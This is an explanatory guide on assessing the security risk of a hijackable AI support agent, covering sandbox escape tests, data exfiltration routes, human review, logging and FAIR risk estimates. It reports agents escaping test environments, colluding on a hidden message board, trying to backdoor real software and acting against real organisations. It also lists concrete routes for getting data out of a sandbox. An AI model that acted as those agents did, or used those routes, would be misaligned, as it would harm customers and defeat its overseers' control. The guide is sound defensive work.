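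According to SecurityBrief, the plan was to limit the models' network access to installing software packages through an internal service, which fetched the packages from the internet and stored copies. The environment gave the models no direct internet access, as OpenAI (2026) stressed in an update on 28 July, but they always had an indirect connection through this service.

Internal package services are still good practice. Mandiant recommends one for developers' computers after an AI assistant suggested a package that an attacker had poisoned. But an assessor should treat the service as part of the boundary and test it as thoroughly as the gateway.

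A second assumption was that the agents were isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700.

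Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation. By Anthropic's account, the environment was assumed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in software that real people maintain.

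These models had hacking tasks, and OpenAI's were running with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a support agent would try to get out of its sandbox. But both companies have security staff and built the environments themselves, and both were wrong about which systems were connected, so a retailer could easily make the same mistake.

### Checking the connections

Before testing, the retailer's assessor asks the people who run the sandbox to list every connection it has. They list one, to the gateway. The tester then looks for others by trying to reach, from inside the sandbox, an internet server that the tester owns and that is not on any list. The tester checks that server's log to see what arrived.

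The tester also checks whether each internal service the sandbox can reach will contact the outside server on request. The owners of OpenAI's environment would have needed this check, because the environment had no direct connection to find. Kutscher similarly advises testing whether critical systems are "truly segmented", meaning actually separated from the rest of the network.

The tester pairs every forbidden connection with a permitted one, as in the least-privilege tests. Because of what Jing found, the tester checks reading, writing and deleting outside the agent's folder separately. The tester also leaves a file in the sandbox during one case and looks for it in the next. The file is gone because the retailer's harness empties the folder after every email. If it had survived, an attacker's email could have affected someone else's case, much as a poisoned note could.

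Test attacks can reach the live system. In one of Jing's runs without a sandbox, two attacks hit the live system instead of the copy and deleted a protected file. Jing noticed because the test checked a marker after every case, and restored the file. The retailer's tester works on the copy, with fictional customers, and places similar markers on the live system.

### Twenty ways out

The tester puts a file of 1,000 invented customer records in the sandbox and tries to get it out. Because the data starts in the sandbox, the gateway's record limit doesn't affect the result. The tester doesn't try to get data out through the reply that an employee checks and sends, because the assessor tests the employee's review separately.

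| Route | Tried | Let data out |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to a destination that isn't on the allowlist | 6 | 0 |
| Use an allowlisted site through the tester's own account | 5 | 1 |
| Use a permitted function that carries text to an outsider | 4 | 1 |
| Put the data in an image address or link in a draft | 3 | 1 |
| Put the data in a name lookup | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **4** |

The parcel carrier lets anyone open an account and upload delivery lists. The agent needs only to read tracking pages, but the gateway checks only the site's name, so the tester uploads the file to a new account. This is the retailer's version of Mandiant's GitHub test. Two attempts to upload the file to the tester's account at the model provider fail because the gateway replaces the tester's key with the retailer's.

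The refund function has a free-text note, which the payment company emails to whoever receives the refund. The tester puts another customer's name and address in the note. An allowlist can't prevent this, because it has to allow traffic to the payment company, which pays refunds and notifies recipients.

As the map of the deployment suggested, the support software loads images from outside servers when an employee opens a draft, and those requests bypass the gateway. A link in a draft doesn't count as a success, because no data leaves through it unless the employee clicks it.

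The name lookup is a second outbound connection, so the owners were wrong to think they had only one. The agent's web tool looks up a site's address through the cloud company's ordinary name service before the request reaches the gateway. The gateway then refuses the connection and logs a successful block, but the lookup has already carried the data to the tester's log.

The tester chose these routes, so neither 4 in 20 nor the 2 in 20 for the record limit is an attacker's success rate. The assessor can say that at least four ways out exist. Two of them pass through the gateway and two don't. The gateway also enforces the record limit, so one fault there could disable both controls.

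The retailer can close all four channels with small changes. It can give the agent read-only access to the carrier's site, use fixed wording for refund notes, stop the support software from loading outside images, and answer lookups only for names on the list. The tester then has to try again with new variations.

The assessor leaves the allowlist's evidence grade at "tested" and lists the four failures beside it. The allowlist's block on unlisted destinations is graded "attacked" for the six routes tried. The container's isolation from the host is graded only "configured", because the assessor has seen its settings and checked the kernel's version against published flaws, but nobody has tried to break out. A test with enough time and skill to find a new kernel flaw would cost more than the retailer wants to spend.

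The routes also differ in how much data they can move. The tester sends all 1,000 records to the carrier in a single upload. An image address holds about 20 records, and a name lookup holds one or two. A refund note holds only one, so taking the whole database through refund notes would need 400,000 refunds. The assessor lists these amounts next to each route, because an attacker who finds only the refund note can expose a few customers, while one who finds the carrier's upload page can expose all of them.

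## Checking human approval, logging and incident response

The tester got 1,000 invented records out of the sandbox in one upload, and nobody intervened because the test ran on an unmonitored copy of the system. On the live system, an employee can refuse to send a bad reply, which can lower the chance of a leak. Security staff can also shut the agent down once they notice that something is wrong. Detection and response rarely prevent the first harmful act, so the assessor credits them only with making the loss smaller.

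### How often people catch a bad action

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that security staff call approval fatigue.

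Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated classifier, so it had a reason to welcome the result. The testers had nothing of their own at stake and might have taken more care with their own code, but that doesn't as easily explain the decline over a session.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the human testers caught six of the 116 it let through. Human review after the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. An assessor who multiplies the two miss rates together overestimates how much human review adds, because people tend to miss the same commands as the classifier.

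*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found people to be much better reviewers. It had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action themselves let through 40.3% of the excessive actions. A second group, for whom a model screened the actions first, let through 46.1%. A third group wrote its own standing rules in advance, but mostly chose "ask me" and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about. All three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so a manager's assurance that staff check carefully is weak evidence.

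Bad actions were rarer in Anthropic's study than in Yan's. Yan's participants saw 18 plainly worded requests, more than a third of them out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Approval also depended on what the assistant asked to do. Of the participants who decided on each action separately, 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly seems harmful, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

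The retailer's employee is in a position more like that of Anthropic's testers. Nearly all of the 1,000 drafts a day are fine, and one person working eight hours has less than 29 seconds to review each one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and lists human review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a long record of approvals is poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom.

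Asking reviewers fewer and better questions may help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Some of that gap is probably because plans are more often worth rejecting. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination, since they learn little from the name of a familiar service. The retailer could list beside each draft every customer whose records the agent opened while writing it.

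### Testing the retailer's reviewer

To measure how well the employee checks drafts, the assessor mixes 40 planted drafts into two weeks of real work. Each contains an invented customer's details in a reply meant for someone else, and the support software holds the draft back if the employee presses "send". The employee knows that planted drafts may appear, so they probably catch slightly more than they otherwise would.

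The employee stops 12 of the 40 drafts, or 30%, with a 95% range of about 17% to 47%. They stop ten of the 20 drafts that list several customers, but only two of the 20 that contain a single wrong address. An attacker who knew this would steal one address per email, which is slow.

The 30% applies only to data that leaves in a reply. As long as the four exit routes the tester found remain open, a hijacked agent can avoid the reviewer, so the assessor gives the review no credit in the disclosure scenario.

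An approval also has to match what the agent then does. In an early version of Jing's policy gate, an agent could get approval for a file, change its contents and then run it. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact bytes the person approved and letting the agent use it only once. A request that nobody answers counts as refused. The retailer's tester tries the same attack by having the agent rewrite a draft while the employee is reading it. The attack fails because the support software sends the text on the employee's screen.

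### Speed multiplied by time

Once an agent has started doing harm, the loss is roughly its speed multiplied by the time it takes to contain it. Through the gateway, the support agent's account can read about 200 customer records a minute. In a timed drill, the retailer's staff take 30 minutes to cut it off:

$$200 \text{ records per minute} \times 30 \text{ minutes} = 6{,}000 \text{ records}.$$

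The 30 minutes run from the first wrongly opened record to the last, so they include the time before anyone noticed. If the alert never fired, the agent could read all 400,000 records in about 33 hours.

A hard cap would reduce the exposure far more. If the gateway refused to release more than 50 records per session (the handling of one email), a hijacked session would expose at most 50, however slowly the staff reacted. The agent would hit the cap after 15 seconds, long before an alert could reach a person. An ordinary case needs one customer's record, so 50 still leaves room for a business customer asking about dozens of orders under different names. The retailer has no such cap yet, so the current figure is 6,000 records.

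An attacker can start more sessions. Collecting 6,000 records 50 at a time takes 120 hijacked sessions, or about 24,000 emails if one try in 200 succeeds, as in the injection tests. If the attacker has found an email that works every time, 120 emails are enough. The retailer would also need a daily cap to deal with that attacker. It should enforce that cap in the database, because a fault in the gateway could otherwise disable the record limit and both caps together.

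The tester finds that the payment system enforces the refund tool's daily cap by refusing the 51st refund of $100, so a hijacked agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day. But the finance team reviews refunds only once a week, so 350 wrongful refunds, worth $35,000, could go out before anyone checked them.

### How long containment takes in practice

Clinton compares an agent that acts against its operator's intentions to a malicious insider, and organisations are often slow to contain insiders. Ponemon (2026) reports in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 the year before, and contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days. The study, sponsored by the security company DTEX, covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. At 200 records a minute, the support agent would finish copying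 the retailer's whole database on the second day.

The retailer shouldn't use the 67-day average in its formula, though, because Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) attributes 53% of the incidents to careless or negligent employees, who behave very differently from a program reading records in a loop. The average is more useful as a reminder that a company with a response team may still respond slowly.

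Help Net Security describes a case from Mandiant's September report in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other services in less than an hour. No attacker was involved, but the loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, close to the speed of the retailer's agent. If the spending was steady, a team that stopped the loop after 30 minutes would still have lost about $25,000.

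Detection can take much longer than containment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

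Containment within one hour is a good result, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The institute had general monitoring but no system built to watch the tests as they ran, which it has since decided to add. The worst attempt, to slip malicious code into a public software project, failed because a human maintainer rejected it. An assessor who used one hour in the formula would leave out most of the time the agents had.

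### A test without defenders

On 1 December, AISI published a result that readers could easily misuse as evidence about detection. AISI had built a simulated company network with strong security and no planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median GPT-6.2 Astra run as 15.4 hours and $168.

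The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to incidents. The result is strong evidence that a hardened network may not stop a capable attacker, but it doesn't show whether staff would have noticed the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that it doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and responders.

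We also can't assume that defenders would have caught the models just because 15 hours is a long time. AISI said its earlier test networks did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. A model with no reason to avoid alerts may set off many, and such a test doesn't show how well it could avoid them if it tried.

### What the logs must show

Many incident responders rely on the agent's logs to see what they need to contain. The logs must first distinguish the agent's actions from a person's. OpenAI recommends recording, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent carried it out, what it did and to what destination, which approvals applied, and what changed as a result. The retailer's gateway records the agent's account and the case number, but the support software logs each reply under the employee's name and discards the agent's draft, so the assessor asks the retailer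 to keep the draft.

An agent's activity may also be missing from the log that investigators check. Clinton acknowledged in July that the formal audit logs of Anthropic's product Claude Cowork did not include the agent's activity. Customers could get it from a separate data stream if an administrator had set one up. A company that checked only the audit log could have concluded that the agent had done nothing.

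Logs can also lose entries when several programs write to them at once. Jing's system recorded every action when the test cases ran one after another, but it lost 9.66% of the records with two programs writing at the same time, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing removed the loss by making each program wait its turn, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so the missing entries would have gone unnoticed without a separate count. These rates come from one prototype on one computer, but any log that several sessions share needs the same test.

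The agent's own summary can't fill gaps in the log. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber advises keeping the log where the agent can't alter it and checking the agent's claims against it. Zack Korman, head of an AI security company, points out in the same article that OpenAI had all the logs of its July incident and still didn't catch it. So an assessor also has to find out whether anything in the log would cause a person to act.

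How early that happens depends on the signal being monitored. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs an agent's call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. The retailer has a billing alert but no spending cap, so a runaway loop like the accounting agent's could finish before the alert went off. Mandiant suggests watching for odd sequences of tool use, such as a database lookup followed immediately by a call to an outside service.

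The retailer's security team had planned an alert for any record that doesn't belong to the current case. That alert would miss one of the two known holes in the gateway, because when the agent links an email to another customer's account, the gateway treats that customer as part of the case. The team instead sets the alert to fire when one session opens the records of more than 20 customers, a count that doesn't depend on which customers the gateway treats as part of the case.

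Alerts that learn an agent's normal behavior are weaker in the first weeks after the agent goes live or receives a new model. Security specialists from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training body, recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent before tuning its detection rules, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

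### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent (ending the program that runs it) and revoking its access (cancelling the passwords and tokens it was using) as separate operations because either one alone can fail to stop the harm. Another service that still holds a valid token may continue the work after staff stop the agent, and a job that has already started may run to the end after they cancel the token. At the retailer, cancelling the agent's access to the payment tool doesn't recall refunds that the payment company has already accepted.

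The specialists from Amazon and SANS recommend cutting off an agent's credentials and sessions, outgoing traffic, tools and data access at the same time. They also recommend circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. OpenAI accepts automatic responses when the organisation has approved them in advance and their effects are limited, and leaves ambiguous cases to people. A program that suspends an email session after it accesses 20 customers' records fits both recommendations, because a false alarm would at worst delay one reply.

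Staff are more likely to use a shutoff switch that doesn't stop everything. In Claude Cowork, administrators can cut off all connections for every user, remove access from particular groups, or disable only the actions that change data in one service. Clinton advises planning all three levels before an incident. The retailer has only one switch, which shuts down the whole support inbox.

### The drill

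OpenAI advises rehearsing for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad freedom. The retailer's drill combines the two. The assessor connects the test copy, with its invented customers, to the real alerting system and on-call rota. One manager knows about the drill and can call it off before anyone contacts customers or the police.

The tester acts as the hijacked agent and uses the postcode search to read records at full speed. A script holds a copy of the session's token and keeps reading if someone stops the agent. Seven ordinary cases run at the same time, because a log that is complete for one session may lose entries when eight sessions write to it at once. The tester notes the time of each event and checks whether records can still be read at that point.

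| Event | Minutes since the first wrong record | Records read by then |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the on-call engineer | 14 | 2,800 |
| The engineer stops the agent | 23 | 4,600 |
| The engineer revokes the token, and reading ends | 30 | 6,000 |
| The engineer confirms that reading has ended and lists the customers affected | 52 | 6,000 |

After the agent was stopped, the script read another 1,400 records in the seven minutes the engineer spent finding a colleague with permission to cancel the token. If the team had measured only up to when the agent stopped, it would have reported a loss of 4,600 records over 23 minutes.

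The session passed the 20-customer threshold within six seconds, but the alert took 14 minutes to arrive because the gateway sends its log to the security team's system only every 15 minutes. Sending entries as they occur would have protected nearly 2,800 records without anyone having to react faster. Most of the next nine minutes went to deciding whether to shut the whole inbox. A switch that shuts off a single session would shorten that decision.

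The engineer's list of affected customers, taken from the log, has 5,820 names, but the tester's record has 6,000, so the log lost 3% of the entries. In a real incident, the retailer would have failed to warn 180 people, and once it discovered the gap it could no longer prove that any particular customer was unaffected.

The assessor notes next to the 30-minute result that the drill took place on a Tuesday afternoon with a full team. If the response took longer on a Sunday night, every extra ten minutes would add 2,000 records. One drill gives only one measurement, so the retailer plans another at night and one after each change to the alert or the rota.

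The drill is enough to grade the alert "tested". To see whether it should be graded higher, the tester then runs ten sessions and reads 20 customers' records in each, one fewer than the number that triggers the alert. The tester reads 200 records in total, and nobody notices.

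## Combining the evidence into one estimate

The retailer's assessor now has a success rate for hostile emails, two lists of open routes and the results of a timed drill. The person who accepts the risk will want to know how often the retailer should expect to lose customer data, and what a loss would cost. The assessor has to combine these results in one calculation, and a small mistake in it can change the answer more than tenfold.

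### Frequency and loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for quantifying security risks. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, maintains an open version of it and defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst estimates how many times a year a loss will happen and how much each one will cost, then combines the two estimates.

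The frequency can be split again. FAIR calls an attempt a threat event, whether or not it works, and uses "vulnerability" for the probability that an attempt ends in a loss. That gives

$$\text{losses per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{vulnerability}.$$

Analysts should split a risk only as far as they need to. The assessor could count the retailer's wrong refunds in the pilot's logs, so needed no figure for attempts. Nobody has stolen customer data through the support agent, so for the disclosure scenario the assessor has to estimate the number of attempts and the vulnerability separately. The vulnerability splits into three steps: a hostile email takes control of the model, the gateway releases records it should hold back, and the data leaves the retailer's systems.

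Every step of the estimate has to use the same unit of attack. The retailer's unit is a campaign of 50 emails, which hijacks the model about 22% of the time. Multiplying the number of campaigns by the 0.5% success rate for a single email would understate the risk by a factor of 44.

The Open Group separates controls that prevent losses from controls that limit them, so the retailer's alert and its on-call engineer reduce only the estimated size of a loss. The estimate includes no reduction in either the frequency or the size of losses for the employee who checks replies.

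### How often attackers try

The number of attempts is the hardest input to find evidence for. In April 2026, Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for known injection phrases. Google had a model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended by AI assistants, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained unsophisticated attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts.

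In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Many of these injections were closer to "keep out" signs than to attacks, because the sites' own operators had placed about four fifths of them. The researchers also fed injected pages to 13 models, which followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials. The highest rate came from smaller models reading plain text.

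The retailer receives about 365,000 emails a year. If hostile emails were as common as injected web pages, about three of those emails would be hostile. The comparison is crude, because an inbox whose system can issue refunds is a better target than a web crawler, and a campaign contains many emails.

Counts of real incidents would help more, but little public data exists. A Sophos author wrote in SC Media in August 2026 that prompt injection had not yet caused an enterprise-scale catastrophe, and that the best-known examples were still research demonstrations. Smaller attacks have succeeded, including the Instagram password resets and the unauthorised Cline release. These cases show that attackers try, but we can't use them to estimate a success rate because failed attempts rarely become public.

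The assessor chooses six campaigns a year by judgement, with a range of 2 to 20. The low end is close to the figure from the web-page comparison. The high end comes from the retailer's fraud team, which dealt with 20 organised refund frauds last year and thinks any of those groups could switch to prompt injection. If attacks on inboxes grew as fast as Google's count of malicious pages, by 32% every three months, six campaigns a year would become 18 within twelve months.

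The Open Group wants such a range to contain the true value 90% of the time, and describes a way to test whether an analyst believes it will. The analyst imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and one that pays $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. If the analyst prefers the wheel, the range is too narrow.

The retailer can also replace the guess with a count by running Google's three-stage search on its own inbox. Even a few months of old email would be better evidence than any survey of the web.

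### The first estimate

With the most likely values, the calculation is

$$6 \times 0.22 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.026 \text{ disclosures a year},$$

or about one in 38 years.

The 0.1 is the chance that an attacker finds an open route past the gateway's record limit, and the 0.2 is the chance that the attacker finds one out of the sandbox. Both assume that the attacker picks one route past each control at random from lists like the tester's, where two of 20 routes got past the record limit and four of 20 let data out of the sandbox. Neither factor is the chance that a hole exists, which is 100% because those six routes are open today.

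It is defensible to assume that the agent tries one route past each control, because a campaign that hijacks the model at all does so only 1.1 times on average. An attacker who can't see the gateway therefore has roughly one chance to name a route that works. But a single email can tell the agent to try several routes. If the agent tried five past each control, its chances of getting through would rise to 45% and 72%, and the estimate would rise to 0.42 disclosures a year, or about one every two and a half years. The assessor therefore writes "one route tried per control" next to the result.

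### When one fault opens both limits

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the controls fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. Assuming independence makes the results look impressive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten have a combined failure rate of one in ten billion, provided that their failures are independent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

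At the retailer, one program, the gateway, enforces both limits. According to its change log, staff put it into a pass-through mode for 18 days last year while they looked for a fault. In that mode it checks neither the records nor the destinations. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single problem disables several controls at once. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year, so the assessor uses 5% as the chance that the gateway is misconfigured when an attack arrives.

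If it is, a hijacked agent gets past both limits. In the other 95% of cases, the attacker still needs to find two open routes, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Together,

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.069.$$

Replacing the last two factors with 0.069 gives 6 × 0.22 × 0.069, or about 0.09 disclosures a year. That is one every 11 years instead of one every 38. Nearly three quarters of the new figure comes from the gateway fault, which the first calculation left out.

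FAIR doesn't correct for this by itself, because the Open Group's standard assumes that the risk factors are independent. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR-CAM Standard Artifact (V1.0)*, a separate model, treats controls as interdependent functions that act as a system.

Chemical engineers are stricter about which safeguards count. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified way to estimate the risk of a plant accident. Analysts multiply the frequency of the event that starts the accident by the chance that each protective layer fails. A layer counts only if it can stop the accident whatever started it and whatever the other layers do. Where one cause can disable several layers, the process-safety firm Primatech advises counting only one of them.

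Under that rule, the assessor would credit the record limit and ignore the allowlist. With the gateway fault included, the record limit fails in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5% of attacks, which gives 0.19 disclosures a year. The true figure should be lower, because the allowlist stops some attacks while the gateway works. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* makes the same criticism of the method, arguing that assuming independence can be too optimistic and giving a partly dependent layer no credit can be too pessimistic. The assessor's 0.09 lies between the estimates those two assumptions produce.

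AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) recommends a fuller method for cases like this. A fault tree, of which the 0.069 calculation is a very small example, starts from the loss and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. At the retailer, the gateway fault would appear under both limits, so an analyst would know not to multiply its probability by itself.

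### Layers that overlap

Shared faults are rarely as visible as the retailer's gateway. Controls can also fail together because they work in similar ways. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with checks that approve or block an agent's actions before they run. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang scored them on 560 actions they should have blocked.

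The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss about 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%. Under the same assumption, two judges that each missed 10.5% would together miss 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. A second judge therefore helped much less than its own miss rate would imply, probably in part because the same actions are hard for every judge.

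Yang turns such results into a number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{both fail}}}{\ln g},$$

where *g* is the geometric mean of the two failure rates (the square root of their product). Two independent layers give *n* = 2. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, pairs of judges came out at 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge at 1.9 to 2.1. The retailer's record limit fails 14.5% of the time and its allowlist 24%, both counting the gateway fault, and they fail together 6.9% of the time. By this formula, they are worth about 1.6 layers.

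Yang's result supports mixing different kinds of control, but no attacker adapted to the checks. Yang found no sign of coupling between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases from a field they were not written for, and even an independent second layer adds little protection if it rarely stops anything.

A weak link between two layers can matter a great deal. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and whose failures have a correlation of *ρ*:

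$$P_{\text{both fail}} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For the retailer's two limits, the correlation is only about 0.23, yet it doubles the chance that both fail, from 3.5% to 6.9%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a model protected by seven safeguards. Whenever they had enough data to compare, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than they had predicted from testing each one separately. The retailer could test its whole chain by resending the three emails that compromised the model, with added instructions that name an open route past each limit. This would show whether an attack can get through every step, but three emails are far too few to measure a success rate.

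The attacker's skill is also a common cause. Someone skilled enough to make the model act for them is probably better than average at guessing a working route, so the 0.22 isn't fully independent of the factors after it. The assessor has no data on this and records it as a reason 0.09 may be too low.

### The range and what drives it

A single figure hides how uncertain the inputs are. The lowest reasonable combination is two campaigns a year, a 5% chance of turning the model, and limits that fail independently:

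$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.002.$$

The highest is 20 campaigns, a 53% chance, and the shared gateway fault:

$$20 \times 0.53 \times 0.069 \approx 0.73.$$

The estimate therefore ranges from one disclosure every 500 years to about three every four years. Both ends are unlikely because each occurs only if every input is extreme at once.

FAIR analysts combine uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows which outcomes are common and which are rare. The analyst has to choose how likely each value within a range is. A log-normal distribution, which allows a few very high values, is a sensible choice for inputs that span a factor of ten.

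Suppose the assessor uses log-normal distributions for the number of campaigns and the chance of turning the model, treats both ranges as 90% ranges, and keeps the last factor at 0.069. The median result is then about 0.07 disclosures a year, and 90% of results fall between about 0.014 and 0.37. This range is much narrower than 0.002 to 0.73 because the two inputs are rarely both very high or both very low. It would be wider if they rose together, as they might if a model that became easy to turn attracted more attackers.

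To see which input matters most, the assessor changes one at a time and leaves the others at their most likely values.

| Input | Range | Disclosures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 2 to 20 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Chance that a campaign turns the model | 5% to 53% | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Chance of the gateway fault | 1% to 20% | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Routes tried past each control | 1 to 5 | 0.09 to 0.47 |

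The gateway fault has a wide range because 18 days in a single year is little evidence. The number of campaigns has the largest effect of the first three inputs, and the retailer has almost no control over it. The number of routes has an even larger effect, but the 0.002 to 0.73 range covers only attackers who try one route past each control. With five routes, the top of the range would be nearly four disclosures a year.

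### Whether to count the model's resistance

Many security engineers would leave the 22% out of the calculation. Podala Narasimha argues that training and filters only make misbehaviour less likely, and that attackers can discover how they fail. Specialists from Amazon and the SANS Institute write, in guidance covered by Help Net Security, that "the model is never the control." The SC Media article advises companies to assume the model is already breached.

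On this view, every campaign turns the model:

$$6 \times 0.069 \approx 0.41 \text{ disclosures a year},$$

or about one every two and a half years.

The best argument for this figure is that a model's resistance can disappear suddenly. The retailer's 22% applies only to attackers about as skilled as its testers. If someone posted an email that reliably made the model obey, as people on Telegram shared the trick for Meta's assistant, the 22% could approach 100% within days, and more people would probably try the attack. Twenty campaigns a year against a model that always obeyed would cause about 1.4 disclosures, well above the top of the assessor's range.

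Others prefer the measured rate. The Open Group warns that analysts who look only at the worst case consider what is possible instead of what is probable. If the assessor sets the model's factor to 1, a model that obeys one hostile email in 200 gets the same score as one that obeys them all, and the retailer can't tell whether a more resistant model is worth paying for. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. The gateway's factors also come from a tester of limited skill, and setting those to 1 too would make the estimate six disclosures a year, which is only the number of attackers.

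Much of this dispute arises because the two figures serve different purposes. Podala Narasimha is designing a system, and a designer needs to know what still holds after the model fails. The 0.41 is better for deciding which permissions the agent should have and how much to spend on the gateway, and it stays valid when the model changes. The 0.09 is better for budgeting and for comparing the agent with the retailer's other risks, but it is valid only for the model version it was estimated on.

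The assessor therefore uses 0.09 as the estimate and reports 0.41 beside it. If the person accepting the risk would tolerate 0.09 but not 0.41, that decision depends on the model continuing to resist, and the retailer should improve the gateway before relying on the estimate.

### The size of the loss

In the drill, the agent read 6,000 records before staff cut it off. The assessor uses that figure as the loss from a disclosure the team notices, although only one of the four routes the tester found for sending data out, the parcel carrier's upload page, could carry that many records quickly.

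FAIR divides the cost into primary losses, which follow directly from the event, and secondary losses, which come from the reactions of customers, regulators and courts. The retailer's finance team expects to pay $60,000 for investigators and lawyers, plus $15 per customer for notices and support, which comes to $150,000 for 6,000 customers. It puts the chance of a fine or lawsuit at one in four and the cost at $400,000, which adds $100,000 on average. At 0.09 disclosures a year, the expected loss is

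$$0.09 \times \$250{,}000 \approx \$20{,}000 \text{ a year}.$$

That average is useful for budgeting, but in about 91% of years the retailer would lose nothing, and in the others it would lose $150,000 or more.

The average also leaves out the rare very large loss. Suppose the team failed to notice one disclosure in 20, and the agent copied all 400,000 records. The average loss would then be

$$0.95 \times 6{,}000 + 0.05 \times 400{,}000 = 25{,}700 \text{ records},$$

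more than four times the drill's figure, with most of it coming from the one case in 20. The Open Group describes the same pattern for information systems generally, where most losses are small and a few are enormous. The assessor has no evidence for the one in 20, so the report gives the 6,000 as the loss when the alert works and the 400,000 as the loss when it doesn't.

### The charge of false precision

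Some colleagues will object that reporting the product to two decimal places makes it look more certain than it is, because the six campaigns are a judgement and the 5% comes from one episode.

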